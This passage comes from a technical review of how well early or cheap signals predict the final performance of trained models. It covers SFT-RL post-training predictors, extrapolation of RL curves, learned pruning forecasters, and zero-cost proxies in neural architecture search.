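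Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this assumption with hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. In one set of experiments, they varied how many worked solutions the models trained on and the number of passes through them. In another, they kept the training procedure fixed and varied the data, for example by using only the shortest solutions. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

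The best model before reinforcement learning was often not the best afterwards. Training for eight passes through the same data gave a higher score before reinforcement learning than two passes did, but a visibly worse result after it. Training on short solutions also raised the early score quickly, but those models gained less later. With Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning improved the early score substantially, but repeated passes made the final result worse.

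Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the model's loss on worked solutions outside its training data, which rises when the model memorises its training examples. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. The table uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare them with ordinary accuracy. Spearman's correlation has the same range as Kendall's τ but is usually higher for the same rankings.

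| What varied | Model | Accuracy | Loss on unseen solutions | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of data | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of data | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Pass@64 probably works because this kind of reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already produces sometimes. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem one time in five. The first model is more accurate, at 50% versus 20%, but its Pass@64 is also 50%, while the second model's is almost 100%. The second model therefore has correct answers to learn from on every problem.

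Loss on unseen solutions isn't comparable between models trained on different data, because some solutions resemble one model's training data more than another's. Pass@64 avoids this but requires many attempts at every problem. Accuracy was still informative, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, so it could be used to remove clearly weak models even where the highest-scoring model would not turn out best. The evidence covers only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning method, and the table leaves out Qwen3 because its final results were too similar to rank usefully.

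### Extrapolating reinforcement-learning runs

Could a developer start reinforcement learning on every model and extend the curves? Researchers often describe such runs with an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R is the score, C the computing used, R₀ the starting score and A the eventual ceiling. M is the amount of computing at which the run is halfway to its ceiling, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. While C is much smaller than M, the curve is close to R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/M)^B. A high ceiling reached slowly then looks almost the same as a low ceiling reached quickly.

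For example, suppose two runs start at 20% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and M = 10, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and M = 17.5. After one unit of compute, they score 23.6% and 23.8%, so a filter would need an extremely precise measurement to tell them apart. After 100 units, they score 56% and 80%.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also finds, from real runs, that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably until the curve starts to level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the fitted ceiling for one run on a mathematics benchmark was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. An S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) matched the early scores about equally well, and the better predictor of later scores varied between runs and benchmarks.

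Waiting longer before ranking candidates helps, but it can take a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports more stable curve fits after excluding the very early part of training, and most of its fits begin after about 1,500 GPU-hours. A filter applied before then may have little data to extrapolate from.

### How quickly early scores become useful

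In automated discovery, where a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to solve a problem, rankings taken later in a run predict the final ranking better. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 harnesses, which are sets of rules for choosing which earlier programs the model should build on, across 12 combinations of language model and mathematical problem. After 10% of the steps, the rank correlation between the best score so far and the final score ranged from 0.00 to 0.47. At 50%, it was above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.65 for the other.

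Part of that rise is automatic because a run keeps its best program, so its score never falls. A run that finds nothing better in its second half finishes with its halfway score. A network's score, however, can fall during training, and the ranking of Städeli and colleagues' image-recognition networks was worse at epoch 50 than at epoch 10.

Gupta and colleagues also used their recorded runs to simulate pruning with a budget equal to five full runs. Completing five runs with randomly chosen harnesses gave an average best score of 84.54%. Starting 17 runs and keeping only the leader after a quarter of the steps raised this slightly, to 84.87%. Starting 12 and keeping 5, then 2, then 1, at equal intervals, gave 85.75%. In one case, a geometry problem with Qwen3-4B, the single early cut lowered the score from 51.08% to 45.48%, while the gradual cuts raised it to 52.42%.

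Partial runs are also informative in preference tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied the learning rate and a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. After about 30% of training, the rank correlation with the final combined benchmark score was between 0.85 and 0.90 for models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 0.76 at 8 billion and 0.63 at 14 billion. Each configuration was trained only once, so these figures don't measure how much the rankings would change with a different random seed.

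The choice of score mattered even at the end of training, so more training cannot fix a filter that uses the wrong measure. Mahadik and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.14 between validation loss and the combined benchmark score, pooled across model sizes. At the smallest size, the configuration with the lowest loss had the worst chat quality.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

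Developers can also save money by running the whole comparison on smaller models, but this works only if the same choices win at a larger size. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, they often did not. The chat-quality rankings of nine configurations agreed fairly well between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, but correlated negatively with the rankings at 4 billion and above. The configuration that won at 1.7 billion was the worst of the nine at 4 billion on the combined benchmark score, but a partial run of the 4-billion model identified its best configuration.

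Rankings from small models have been more reliable for choosing training data. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of text by training models of several sizes on each. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would do better at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, equivalent to a Kendall's τ of about 0.6.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which used models as small as 4 million parameters, notes that the benchmark accuracy of very small models is noisy or no better than guessing. Scores based on the probability a model gives the right answer can help, because a model may give that answer slightly more probability without choosing it. With such scores, *DataDecide* could predict more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the computing.

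The learning rate used to train the small models also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs and found rank correlations below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates. With much smaller learning rates, the correlations rose above 0.92 for all three small models tested. This is consistent with the bias towards low learning rates, because the developer here is comparing datasets at the same rate, not choosing between rates.

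An imperfect ranking can still lead to a good choice. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a 760-million-parameter model performed much better when trained on data chosen with the help of smaller models than on randomly chosen data. This held for every small-model size tested, down to 125 million parameters, although the benefit began to shrink once the small model's training compute was about a quarter of the large model's.

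## Forecasting final performance from partial training

A filter can rank runs by their predicted final performance instead of their current accuracy. A simple way to make this prediction is to fit a curve to each run's accuracy so far and extend it to the end of training.

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, fitted a weighted mixture of 11 curve shapes to each run's learning curve. They sampled many plausible fits instead of using only the best one. This let them estimate the chance that a run would beat the best result so far, and they stopped the run if that chance was below 5%. Hyperparameter search became roughly twice as fast.

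The method uses only the run's own learning curve, so it needs a long stretch of training before its predictions are useful. Wistuba and Pedapati (2020), in *Learning to Rank Learning Curves*, found that the method's predictions from short curves were too low and led it to stop every run after a few epochs. They had to prevent it from stopping runs before epoch 30 of 100.

*Learning Curve Prediction with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, Falkner and colleagues, 2017) introduced LCNet, a neural network that also learns from other runs. It uses a run's hyperparameters to predict the shape of its learning curve, so it can make a prediction before the run starts. Klein and colleagues still found the last measured value "hard to beat" as a forecast when they needed a single number without an uncertainty estimate, because many of their runs quickly came close to their final performance.

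### How a learned forecaster works

In November 2026, Städeli and colleagues published Survival-of-the-Fittest training, a pruning scheme that ranks networks by a learned forecast. The forecaster learns from completed runs to predict the final accuracy of a run. For each checkpoint, it uses measurements from that checkpoint and the three before it, the changes between them, and the epoch number.

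Städeli and colleagues compared several kinds of measurement. The simplest is the history of accuracy and loss. Another is a set of weight statistics, such as the mean, variance and range, for the whole network and sometimes for each layer. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020), a model using 56 such statistics per network explained about 98% of the variation in accuracy among small trained networks, without running those networks on any images. The most elaborate measurement comes from SANE, a separate network that compresses a checkpoint into short lists of numbers and learns to rebuild the weights from them.

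Once trained, the forecaster stays fixed. At the first cut, it predicts the final accuracy of every network in a new group. The system keeps the top fraction by predicted accuracy and permanently stops training the rest. It repeats this every five epochs until one network remains or training ends.

The study used nine populations of image-recognition networks. Six contain between 1,000 and 2,560 convolutional networks (CNNs, a standard design for images), each trained for 50 epochs. The networks differ only in random seed in two of these populations, and also in hyperparameters in the other four. The remaining three populations are much more varied. Two each contain 192 versions of ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional design, with widely different widths (numbers of units per layer). The third contains 147 vision transformers (ViTs), which apply the architecture behind language models to images.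 The standard deviation of final accuracy was less than 1 percentage point in the seed-only populations and 22.8 points among the ViTs.

All these networks had finished training before the study began, so the pruning was simulated on recorded runs. At each cut, the forecaster could use only the record up to that epoch. Städeli and colleagues then looked up how accurate the pruned networks had been at the end of training to calculate the best-survivor gap, which is the final accuracy lost to pruning.

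### Pruning results

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for forecasts of final accuracy. Each population went through 15 pruning schedules, combining three starting epochs with five retention rates from 10% to 90%. The boosted trees forecast by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Networks ranked by | Six CNN populations | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Three varied populations |
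|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 0.51 | 3.87 | 2.49 | 12.67 | 6.43 |
| Curve extrapolation | 0.62 | 4.61 | 2.23 | 13.51 | 6.89 |
| LCNet | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 6.45 | 2.47 |
| Boosted trees: accuracy and loss history | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Boosted trees: history and weight statistics | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Boosted trees: history and averaged SANE encoding | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 5.40 | 1.85 |
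| Transformer: history and full SANE encoding | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 28.11 | 9.91 |

In the three varied populations, pruning by current accuracy lost 6.4 points on average, compared with 2.5 for LCNet and 0.17 for the best forecaster. Current accuracy predicts final performance poorly in these populations because the models' ranking keeps changing during training. Among the ResNet-18s trained on Tiny ImageNet, the ranking was further from the final order at epoch 50 than at epoch 10.

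Most of the improvement came from learning how similar runs had continued. Curve extrapolation and this study's simplified LCNet both used only the accuracy history, without hyperparameters, but LCNet had learned from completed runs in the same population and lost far less. The boosted trees, using both accuracy and loss, did better still. Adding weight statistics narrowed the gap by a further 0.34 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.51). They made a larger difference to which other networks survived. When K networks survived, the share of the true top K among them rose from 20% to 72%.

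Results differed widely between populations, which the averages don't show. On Tiny ImageNet, LCNet did as well as the boosted trees with weight statistics, and the averaged SANE encoding did better than both. The same encoding lost 5.4 points on the ViTs, where the Transformer lost 28. A developer therefore has to check a forecaster on completed runs from the population being forecast, and the more elaborate forecaster may be worse.

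A few aggressive schedules also account for much of the loss. Among the ViTs, curve extrapolation lost more than 60 points under each of the three schedules that started at epoch 20 and kept half of the networks or fewer at each cut. By a rough calculation, these three schedules produced about 97% of its total loss across all 15. The boosted trees using weight statistics lost almost nothing under the same three schedules, which saved about 90% of the training epochs.

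In the six CNN populations, choosing networks by current accuracy lost only half a point, and no learned forecaster improved on that by more than 0.13 points. Rankings changed there too, but mostly between networks with nearly equal accuracy. In one seed-only population, Städeli and colleagues counted reversals in which the two networks were at least 2 points apart both before and after. They found 23,817 between the first two checkpoints, 74 between the next two, then one, and none after that.

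The savings count only training epochs. They leave out the compute needed to calculate weight statistics and to train and run SANE, which could exceed the compute saved in a small population. A developer without records of earlier training runs would also have to train some networks to the end before training the forecaster.

### When a forecast beats the current score

A forecast adds the most while the current score is still a poor predictor of the final one. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested this on 1,560 runs of small networks that learned mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs. They trained forecasters on 12 families of functions and tested them on a thirteenth, holding out each family in turn. After 12 epochs, a compact summary of the training history predicted the final error 30% more accurately than the current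 validation error did. The advantage was 21% after 24 epochs and indistinguishable from zero after 48.

The number of completed runs also mattered. The forecasters above learned from 1,000. When Hofmann and Mäder used only 200, the same kind of forecaster was still much better than the current error at epoch 12, but about 15% worse at epoch 48. A developer with few completed runs may therefore do best to forecast at the first cuts and rank by current performance later.

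*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) compared batch sizes for language models and found that picking the current leader worked well very early but was worse than extrapolation for most of training. In one comparison, extrapolation became the better method only after 40% of the run.

### Prediction error and ranking quality

A forecaster with a lower average error can keep worse candidates. Suppose one forecaster predicts the final accuracy of 99 out of 100 runs exactly but is 20 points too low for the best run. Its average error is 0.2 points, yet it will discard the best run if enough others finish within 20 points of it. A forecaster that is 5 points too low for every run has an average error 25 times larger, but it ranks the runs correctly.

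Prediction errors affect pruning only when they move a candidate across the cut-off, but standard error measures include every candidate, even the many that any reasonable filter would prune.

Städeli and colleagues found that lower prediction error did not always mean better pruning on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s. A recurrent network (which processes a sequence step by step) using SANE encodings had 45% lower prediction error than LCNet but lost slightly more in pruning, 0.33 points against 0.31. Boosted trees with weight statistics had 14% higher error than LCNet and lost nothing. The researchers measured prediction error on one group of networks and pruning on another, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked the recurrent network.

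A forecaster can also predict accuracy well over a short range but be of little use for pruning if the learning curves cross later. Städeli and colleagues trained some forecasters to predict accuracy five epochs ahead, which is much easier than predicting final accuracy. LCNet typically explained 98% of the variation in accuracy at that range, compared with 86% for final accuracy. But in the varied populations, the best policy using five-epoch forecasts reduced the average gap only from 6.3 to 4.8 points, and the confidence interval included zero improvement.

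One response is to train the forecaster on comparisons. Wistuba and Pedapati gave each run a score f and set the predicted probability that run i will finish ahead of run j to

e^(f_i − f_j) / (1 + e^(f_i − f_j)).

Training penalises wrong orderings of the candidates instead of errors in their predicted accuracies. An earlier forecaster had by far the smallest squared error but produced unstable rankings, because small changes in its predictions reordered the candidates.

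In searches over 200 network designs on each of five image collections, the comparison-trained forecaster used a seventh to a third as much computing as the earlier one. On one collection, it found the same best design as full training in 11 GPU-hours instead of 1,021. But it missed the best design on three of the five collections, by 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, while the earlier forecaster never missed it. Part of this difference may come from how readily each forecaster stopped runs, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of training on comparisons. This training also counts all pairs, including those far from the cut-off.

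### Recognising the configuration

Städeli and colleagues warn that the perfect score on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s may arise partly because the forecaster identifies each network's configuration instead of judging how well training is going. When they ranked these networks by forecasts from weight statistics, the survivors included 99% of the networks that should have survived. The networks differ mainly in width, and weight statistics can reveal width because standard initialisation methods give wider layers smaller weights. Separating the effect of configuration from that of training progress would take a comparison forecaster that receives the configuration directly, which they did not test.

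The way Städeli and colleagues split their data could add to the problem. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) built populations of this type as grids in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, with width on one axis and a setting such as batch size or learning rate on the other. They trained three networks with different seeds at each point. Städeli and colleagues split their populations by network rather than by configuration, so a test network could have the same configuration as a training network and differ only in its seed.

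Unterthiner and colleagues used a single seed per configuration so that a forecaster could not succeed by recognising configurations it had already seen. In an older collection with three seeds per configuration, they found that the gap between training and test performance varied about a hundred times less among networks that differed only in seed than across the whole collection. A forecaster that recognises a configuration in such a collection can therefore predict the gap closely from the other seeds.

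If wide networks finished best in the old population, the forecaster would favour them in a new one too. This is harmless where wide networks are better, although the developer could then have chosen them by width without training anything. If all the new networks have the same width, the forecaster loses part of its advantage. It does harm when the old pattern no longer holds, for example because a smaller dataset makes wide networks overfit or a new training method makes narrow ones competitive. The filter would then stop training good narrow networks early, and the developer would see only wide ones finish.

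Experiments suggest that a network's configuration carries much of the information useful for forecasting its final performance. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 networks for 15 epochs each, across three architectures and two image datasets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a forecaster using five epochs of loss and training accuracy was wrong by about 7.5 points on average. Adding four hyperparameters, including the learning rate and batch size, cut the average error to about 4.0 points.

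Measurements from inside the network also helped. When the forecaster didn't have the hyperparameters, adding weight growth and gradient consistency reduced its error by 2.6 points. These measurements may help because they reflect the state of training, but they may also reveal the hyperparameters indirectly, since a high learning rate tends to make the weights grow faster. Naik and colleagues found that scrambling the hyperparameters did little harm to the accuracy of a forecaster that also had the training measurements. They think the measurements already contained much of the same information.

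Naik and colleagues also tested forecasters on image collections and network designs they had not been trained on. A forecaster trained on ResNet-18 runs with CIFAR-10 photographs was wrong by 31.3 points on average for ResNet-18 runs with pictures of clothing, about eight times the error of a forecaster trained on the clothing runs. Most of the error arose because typical accuracy is much higher on the clothing pictures. The forecasters were better at ranking the runs, and when only the image collection changed, the rank correlation between predicted and final accuracy stayed between 0.52 and 0.89. A filter that keeps the top quarter could therefore still be useful on a new dataset where a filter with a fixed accuracy threshold would fail badly. When the network design changed instead, the rank correlation was 0.60 for a move from ResNet-18 to a simple fully connected network on CIFAR-10,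 and at least 0.89 for moves between the two convolutional designs.

### A threshold learned from 90 runs

A learned filter can be as simple as one number. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (Claret, Gygax and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a filter for ES-HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks through mutation and selection. The method has many interacting hyperparameters, and with most settings the networks never learn. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10. Even the best runs reached only 0.275, so the study is useful as a test of pruning rather than of digit recognition.

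Claret and colleagues ran 30 random configurations three times each, for 17 generations. They scored each run by the median of its best accuracies in all generations so far and called the top fifth successful. The successful runs first rose above 0.10 at generation 3 on average, rounded up, so they chose that generation for deciding whether to stop a run. They then tried every score observed at generation 3 as a threshold and chose the one that best balanced keeping successful runs against letting failures through. The rule stops a run if its score at generation 3 is 0.140 or lower.

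The test for false rejections used 90 stopped runs, resumed and trained to completion, and 90 runs that had passed. Of the 83 successful runs, the rule had stopped 8, all of them slow starters. It had also passed 14 runs that failed. The rule saved 41.6% of the computation, but the saving would differ in an ordinary search because the test set contained roughly equal numbers of stopped and passing runs by design.

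The rule works because success appears early in this system. Of the runs still performing at chance in generation 3, 87% stayed there to the end, while successful runs typically improved sharply in the first generation and then changed little.

Full searches show the cost more clearly. The table compares the rule with Hyperband and with a search that pruned nothing.

| | Learned threshold | Hyperband | No pruning |
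|---|---|---|---|
| Generations computed | 10,656 | 29,574 | 40,260 |
| Best final accuracy | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

The top 5% of runs averaged 0.206 with the threshold and 0.195 with Hyperband, so the rule gave better typical results, but its best result was worse. Some of the shortfall may reflect the smaller budget, since the unpruned search computed nearly four times as many generations and had more chances to produce an exceptional run.

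The threshold failed when Claret and colleagues applied it to records from the late stage of an earlier search. By then the search had concentrated on good configurations, and more of the best runs started slowly. The threshold would have kept only 31% of the top fifth of runs and stopped the best one, lowering the best accuracy from 0.275 to 0.245. It had been fitted to detect whether a run would learn at all, but the developer now needed to distinguish good runs from slightly better ones. Refitting the threshold as the search improves is an obvious remedy, although retraining a forecaster only on surviving runs creates other problems.

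### Pausing runs instead of stopping them

False rejections do less harm if the system can reverse them. In freeze-thaw optimisation, the system saves a weak-looking run and may resume it later if the forecast improves. When Domhan and colleagues wrote in 2015, an early version of this idea did not yet work well for deep networks, possibly because it assumed a single shape for all learning curves.

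Newer methods use forecasters trained on large numbers of artificial learning curves. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, included curves with heavy noise, sudden collapses and later recoveries. Their forecaster uses the hyperparameters and partial curves of all the runs so far to predict how each could continue, which helps the search choose which run to train next. New observations can therefore lead the search to resume a neglected run.

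The training also makes it harder for the forecaster to carry old biases into a new search. ICICLE labels the hyperparameters randomly in each artificial task, so the forecaster cannot learn in advance that a particular setting, such as greater width, is good, and must infer from the current runs which settings matter.

Fredsgaard and colleagues tested ICICLE on recorded runs from 86 image-classification tasks. They measured how far the best result found fell short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. ICICLE's average shortfall was 0.103, compared with 0.133 for Quick-Tune, a forecaster that had learned from related tasks. The advantage was clear on the tasks with a 16-hour budget but not on those with 1 or 4 hours. Paused runs still take up storage, and a run that the forecaster keeps ranking low will never resume.

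## Which architectures fast predictors favour

In neural architecture search, researchers can describe every candidate exactly, so they can measure which kinds of design a filter tends to keep. Many search spaces, or sets of allowed designs, are built from cells, which are small graphs of operations that the software repeats to form a full network. In NAS-Bench-201, a widely used test space, a cell has six connections, each with one of five options: a large or small convolution (which scans an image with learned filters), pooling (which averages neighbouring values), a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged), or nothing. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 designs. Researchers have trained them all and published the accuracies, so anyone can check a predictor's estimates against them. The DARTS space, named after a search method, has about 10^18 designs, far too many to train.

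### Four kinds of fast predictor

*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compared 31 predictors and showed that they use computing at different stages. Training each design briefly requires no computing in advance, but each prediction takes minutes or hours. A fitted model first needs examples, often hundreds of fully trained networks, and then predicts a new design's performance in under a second. In weight sharing, researchers train one large network, the supernet, which contains every design, and score each design using the supernet's weights. Researchers disagree about how well these scores rank the designs.

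Zero-cost proxies need the least compute. They are formulas that score an untrained network in seconds, usually from one small batch of data. The formulas are fixed, but they count as learned filters here because researchers choose between them by how well their scores matched accuracy in the past.

One such proxy, synflow, needs no data at all, as *ProxyBO* (2021) explains. Take the absolute value of every weight, multiply the weights along each path from input to output, and add up the products to get R. The network's score is then

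synflow = Σ θ × ∂R/∂θ,

where the sum covers every weight θ, and ∂R/∂θ is how fast R changes with that weight. Suppose a network has one input, one output and four hidden units between them, and all its weights are 0.5. Each of the eight weights contributes 0.5 × 0.5, so the score is 2. With eight hidden units the score is 4, although nothing suggests that the wider network will be more accurate. The smaller starting weights of wider layers weaken this effect but do not remove it.

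### Wide and shallow cells

Short training and weight sharing instead favour wide, shallow cells. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) examined the best cells from five popular search methods: NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS and SNAS. They defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on its longest path. Its width is the number of intermediate nodes that take input directly from outside the cell, with nodes that also take input from other nodes counted partially. The five cells were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed.

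Shu and colleagues suspected that these cells were selected because they trained quickly. None of the searches evaluated fully trained networks. DARTS, ENAS and SNAS adjust the design while the shared weights are still training, and AmoebaNet's search trained each candidate for only a few epochs.

To test this, they kept each cell's operations but rewired the connections at random, then trained the resulting networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original DARTS cell learned fastest and most steadily, and narrower, deeper variants learned more slowly. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrower variants failed to learn at all. When they kept the wiring and randomised the operations, learning speed hardly changed.

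The wiring affects training because every node in the widest cell takes the cell's input directly, while the nodes in the narrowest cell form a chain. In a simplified linear model, Shu and colleagues showed that the limit on how abruptly a node's gradient can change is multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of each earlier weight matrix in the chain. If those eigenvalues are all 1.5, the limit for the fifth node is 1.5^4 (about five) times as high as in the wide cell. Abrupt changes make training slower and less stable. Shu and colleagues also measured smoother loss surfaces and less noisy gradients in the wide cells, consistent with the model.

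Faster learning did not reliably lead to better finished networks. After 600 epochs on CIFAR-10, the popular cells beat most of their 13 random variants, but every cell except AmoebaNet's did worse than at least one variant. With 13 variants, one could do better by chance. A more direct test rewired all five cells into the widest and shallowest form. The table shows the change in test error in percentage points, so positive numbers are worse.

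| Original cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| AmoebaNet | +0.15 | −0.27 | +0.94 |
| ENAS | +0.12 | −0.63 | +0.68 |
| DARTS | +0.06 | −0.26 | +0.75 |
| SNAS | −0.19 | −0.58 | +0.21 |

Making the cells wider and shallower helped on CIFAR-100 and hurt on Tiny ImageNet, so the searches were favouring a trait whose benefit depended on the dataset. The popular cells were still competitive, so this preference did little harm. The evidence for why the searches selected them is indirect, because it comes from training the cells separately and not from repeating the searches with longer training.

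### Proxies that favour size and convolutions

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) computed 13 proxies for about 44,000 designs across 28 tasks and measured how strongly each correlated with simple properties of the design. The table gives some results. L2-norm measures the size of the untrained weights. Snip estimates how much the loss would change if each weight were removed. Nwot and jacov measure how differently the untrained network responds to different images. NAS-Bench-101 is another space of cells, and NAS-Bench-301 samples the DARTS space.

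| | More convolutions than pooling, NAS-Bench-201 | Number of active operations, NAS-Bench-201 | Parameters, NAS-Bench-101 | Parameters, NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synflow | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| l2-norm | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| nwot | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| snip | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| jacov | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| True accuracy | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

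Favouring large networks is a mistake only if it goes beyond what accuracy justifies, so the last row is the baseline for each proxy. In NAS-Bench-101, parameter count is almost uncorrelated with accuracy, but its correlation with nwot is 0.74. Under the normal model used earlier for correlated traits, the top 10% of networks by nwot would average 1.3 standard deviations more parameters than the pool, compared with 0.16 for the top 10% by true accuracy.

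If a proxy mostly measures size, a developer could instead simply count the network's parameters or the arithmetic operations it performs (FLOPs). Across all the benchmarks, nwot and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations with accuracy. Snip and another proxy, grasp, did well on NAS-Bench-201, but on the other benchmarks they did worse on average than both parameter count and FLOPs.

Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, found that some of these preferences are built into the proxy. In NAS-Bench-201, l2-norm has the same value for all networks with the same number of convolutions, and nwot rises in steps as convolutions are added. Krishnakumar and colleagues missed this when they reported a correlation of 0.06 for nwot, perhaps because they compared convolutions with pooling instead of counting convolutions on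 their own. Nwot works well in this space because networks with more convolutions tend to be more accurate, but it works poorly on tasks where the number of convolutions does not matter.

The proxies are also weak at separating similar designs. Jacov had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy among networks with one convolution, but none among those with five. Kadlecová and colleagues then fitted a model to simple features of the graph, such as the number of each operation and the shortest path through the cell. With 1,024 trained networks as examples, it predicted accuracy better than a model given all the proxies. A model given both the features and the proxies did best, so the proxies contain some information that the features miss.

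### Correcting the score for size

Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove the biases by dividing each score by the property it favoured:

corrected score = original score / (b + C),

where b is the property, such as the number of active operations, and C controls the strength of the correction. Suppose one network scores 90 with six operations and another scores 50 with three. With C = 0, the corrected scores are 15 and 16.7, and the smaller network wins. With C = 3, they are 10 and 8.3, and the larger one wins.

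They tuned C to remove the bias, to match the property's correlation with true accuracy, or to make the score predict accuracy as well as possible. The table shows the resulting correlations with accuracy for five cases.

| Proxy and favoured property | Original | Bias removed | Bias matched to accuracy | Best for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synflow, active operations (CIFAR-100) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
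| synflow, active operations (ImageNet16-120) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| l2-norm, convolutions over pooling | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| nwot, convolutions over pooling | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| FLOPs, few skip connections | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.43 |

Krishnakumar and colleagues conclude that reducing bias can improve proxies, but the gains are small. The best correction added at most 0.03, and finding it requires knowing the true accuracies. Removing the bias completely always made the proxy worse, and in three cases it left almost nothing, which suggests that those proxies mostly measured the bias.

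A model that learned to combine all 13 proxies worked better. When trained on 100 networks from NAS-Bench-201, a model given only the network designs made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding the proxies raised the correlation to 0.91.

### Good rankings that miss the best designs

A proxy can rank most of a search space well and still miss the best networks. In *ZAPS*, Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026) used each of several proxy rankings to choose 200 networks from NAS-Bench-201, then counted how many of the true top 100 were among them. Nwot had the highest rank correlation of the 13 proxies, 0.775, but its selection on CIFAR-10 included none of the top 100, while random selections included 1.4 on average. Synflow had a lower rank correlation, but its selection included 22 of them, one of which was essentially as accurate as the best network.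 The best network Nwot selected was about 0.8 percentage points worse. This fits Kadlecová and colleagues' finding that most proxies have trouble telling apart networks with many convolutions.

The combined ranking of all 13 proxies also missed all of the top 100. Many of the proxies make the same errors, so averaging does not cancel them out. FLOPs and parameter count, for example, have a correlation of 0.996.

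Touayouch and colleagues did better by training some networks and fitting a model to the results. Their method starts by training 50 networks. Half are designs that the proxies rank highly, and the other half are spread across the whole space so the model can learn where the proxies are wrong. With 200 trained networks in total, the method found 52 of the top 100. Choosing the first 50 at random instead lowered this to 37.

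### How DARTS drifts towards skip connections

Most of the 13 proxies penalise skip connections, but DARTS tends to favour them. Its supernet puts a weighted mixture of all the operations on every connection. Training alternates between the network's ordinary weights and the mixing weights, and at the end DARTS keeps the operation with the largest mixing weight on each connection. The resulting cell is often mostly skip connections and performs badly.

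A skip connection works from the first step because it has no weights to train, while a convolution starts with random weights. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) analyses a connection with three options: a convolution, a skip connection and pooling. The best mixing weight for each is proportional to the combined error of the other two. Suppose the convolution starts with an error of 4 and the others with 2 each. The best weights for the skip connection and the convolution are then in the ratio 6 to 4. If training later cuts the convolution's error to 1, the ratio becomes 3 to 4, but by then the skip connection may have built up a lead that is hard to reverse.

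*Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found a strong correlation between the share of skip connections and test error in five runs of DARTS. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) reports that DARTS chose skip connections for as many as 16 of 16 operations when the supernet was deeper.

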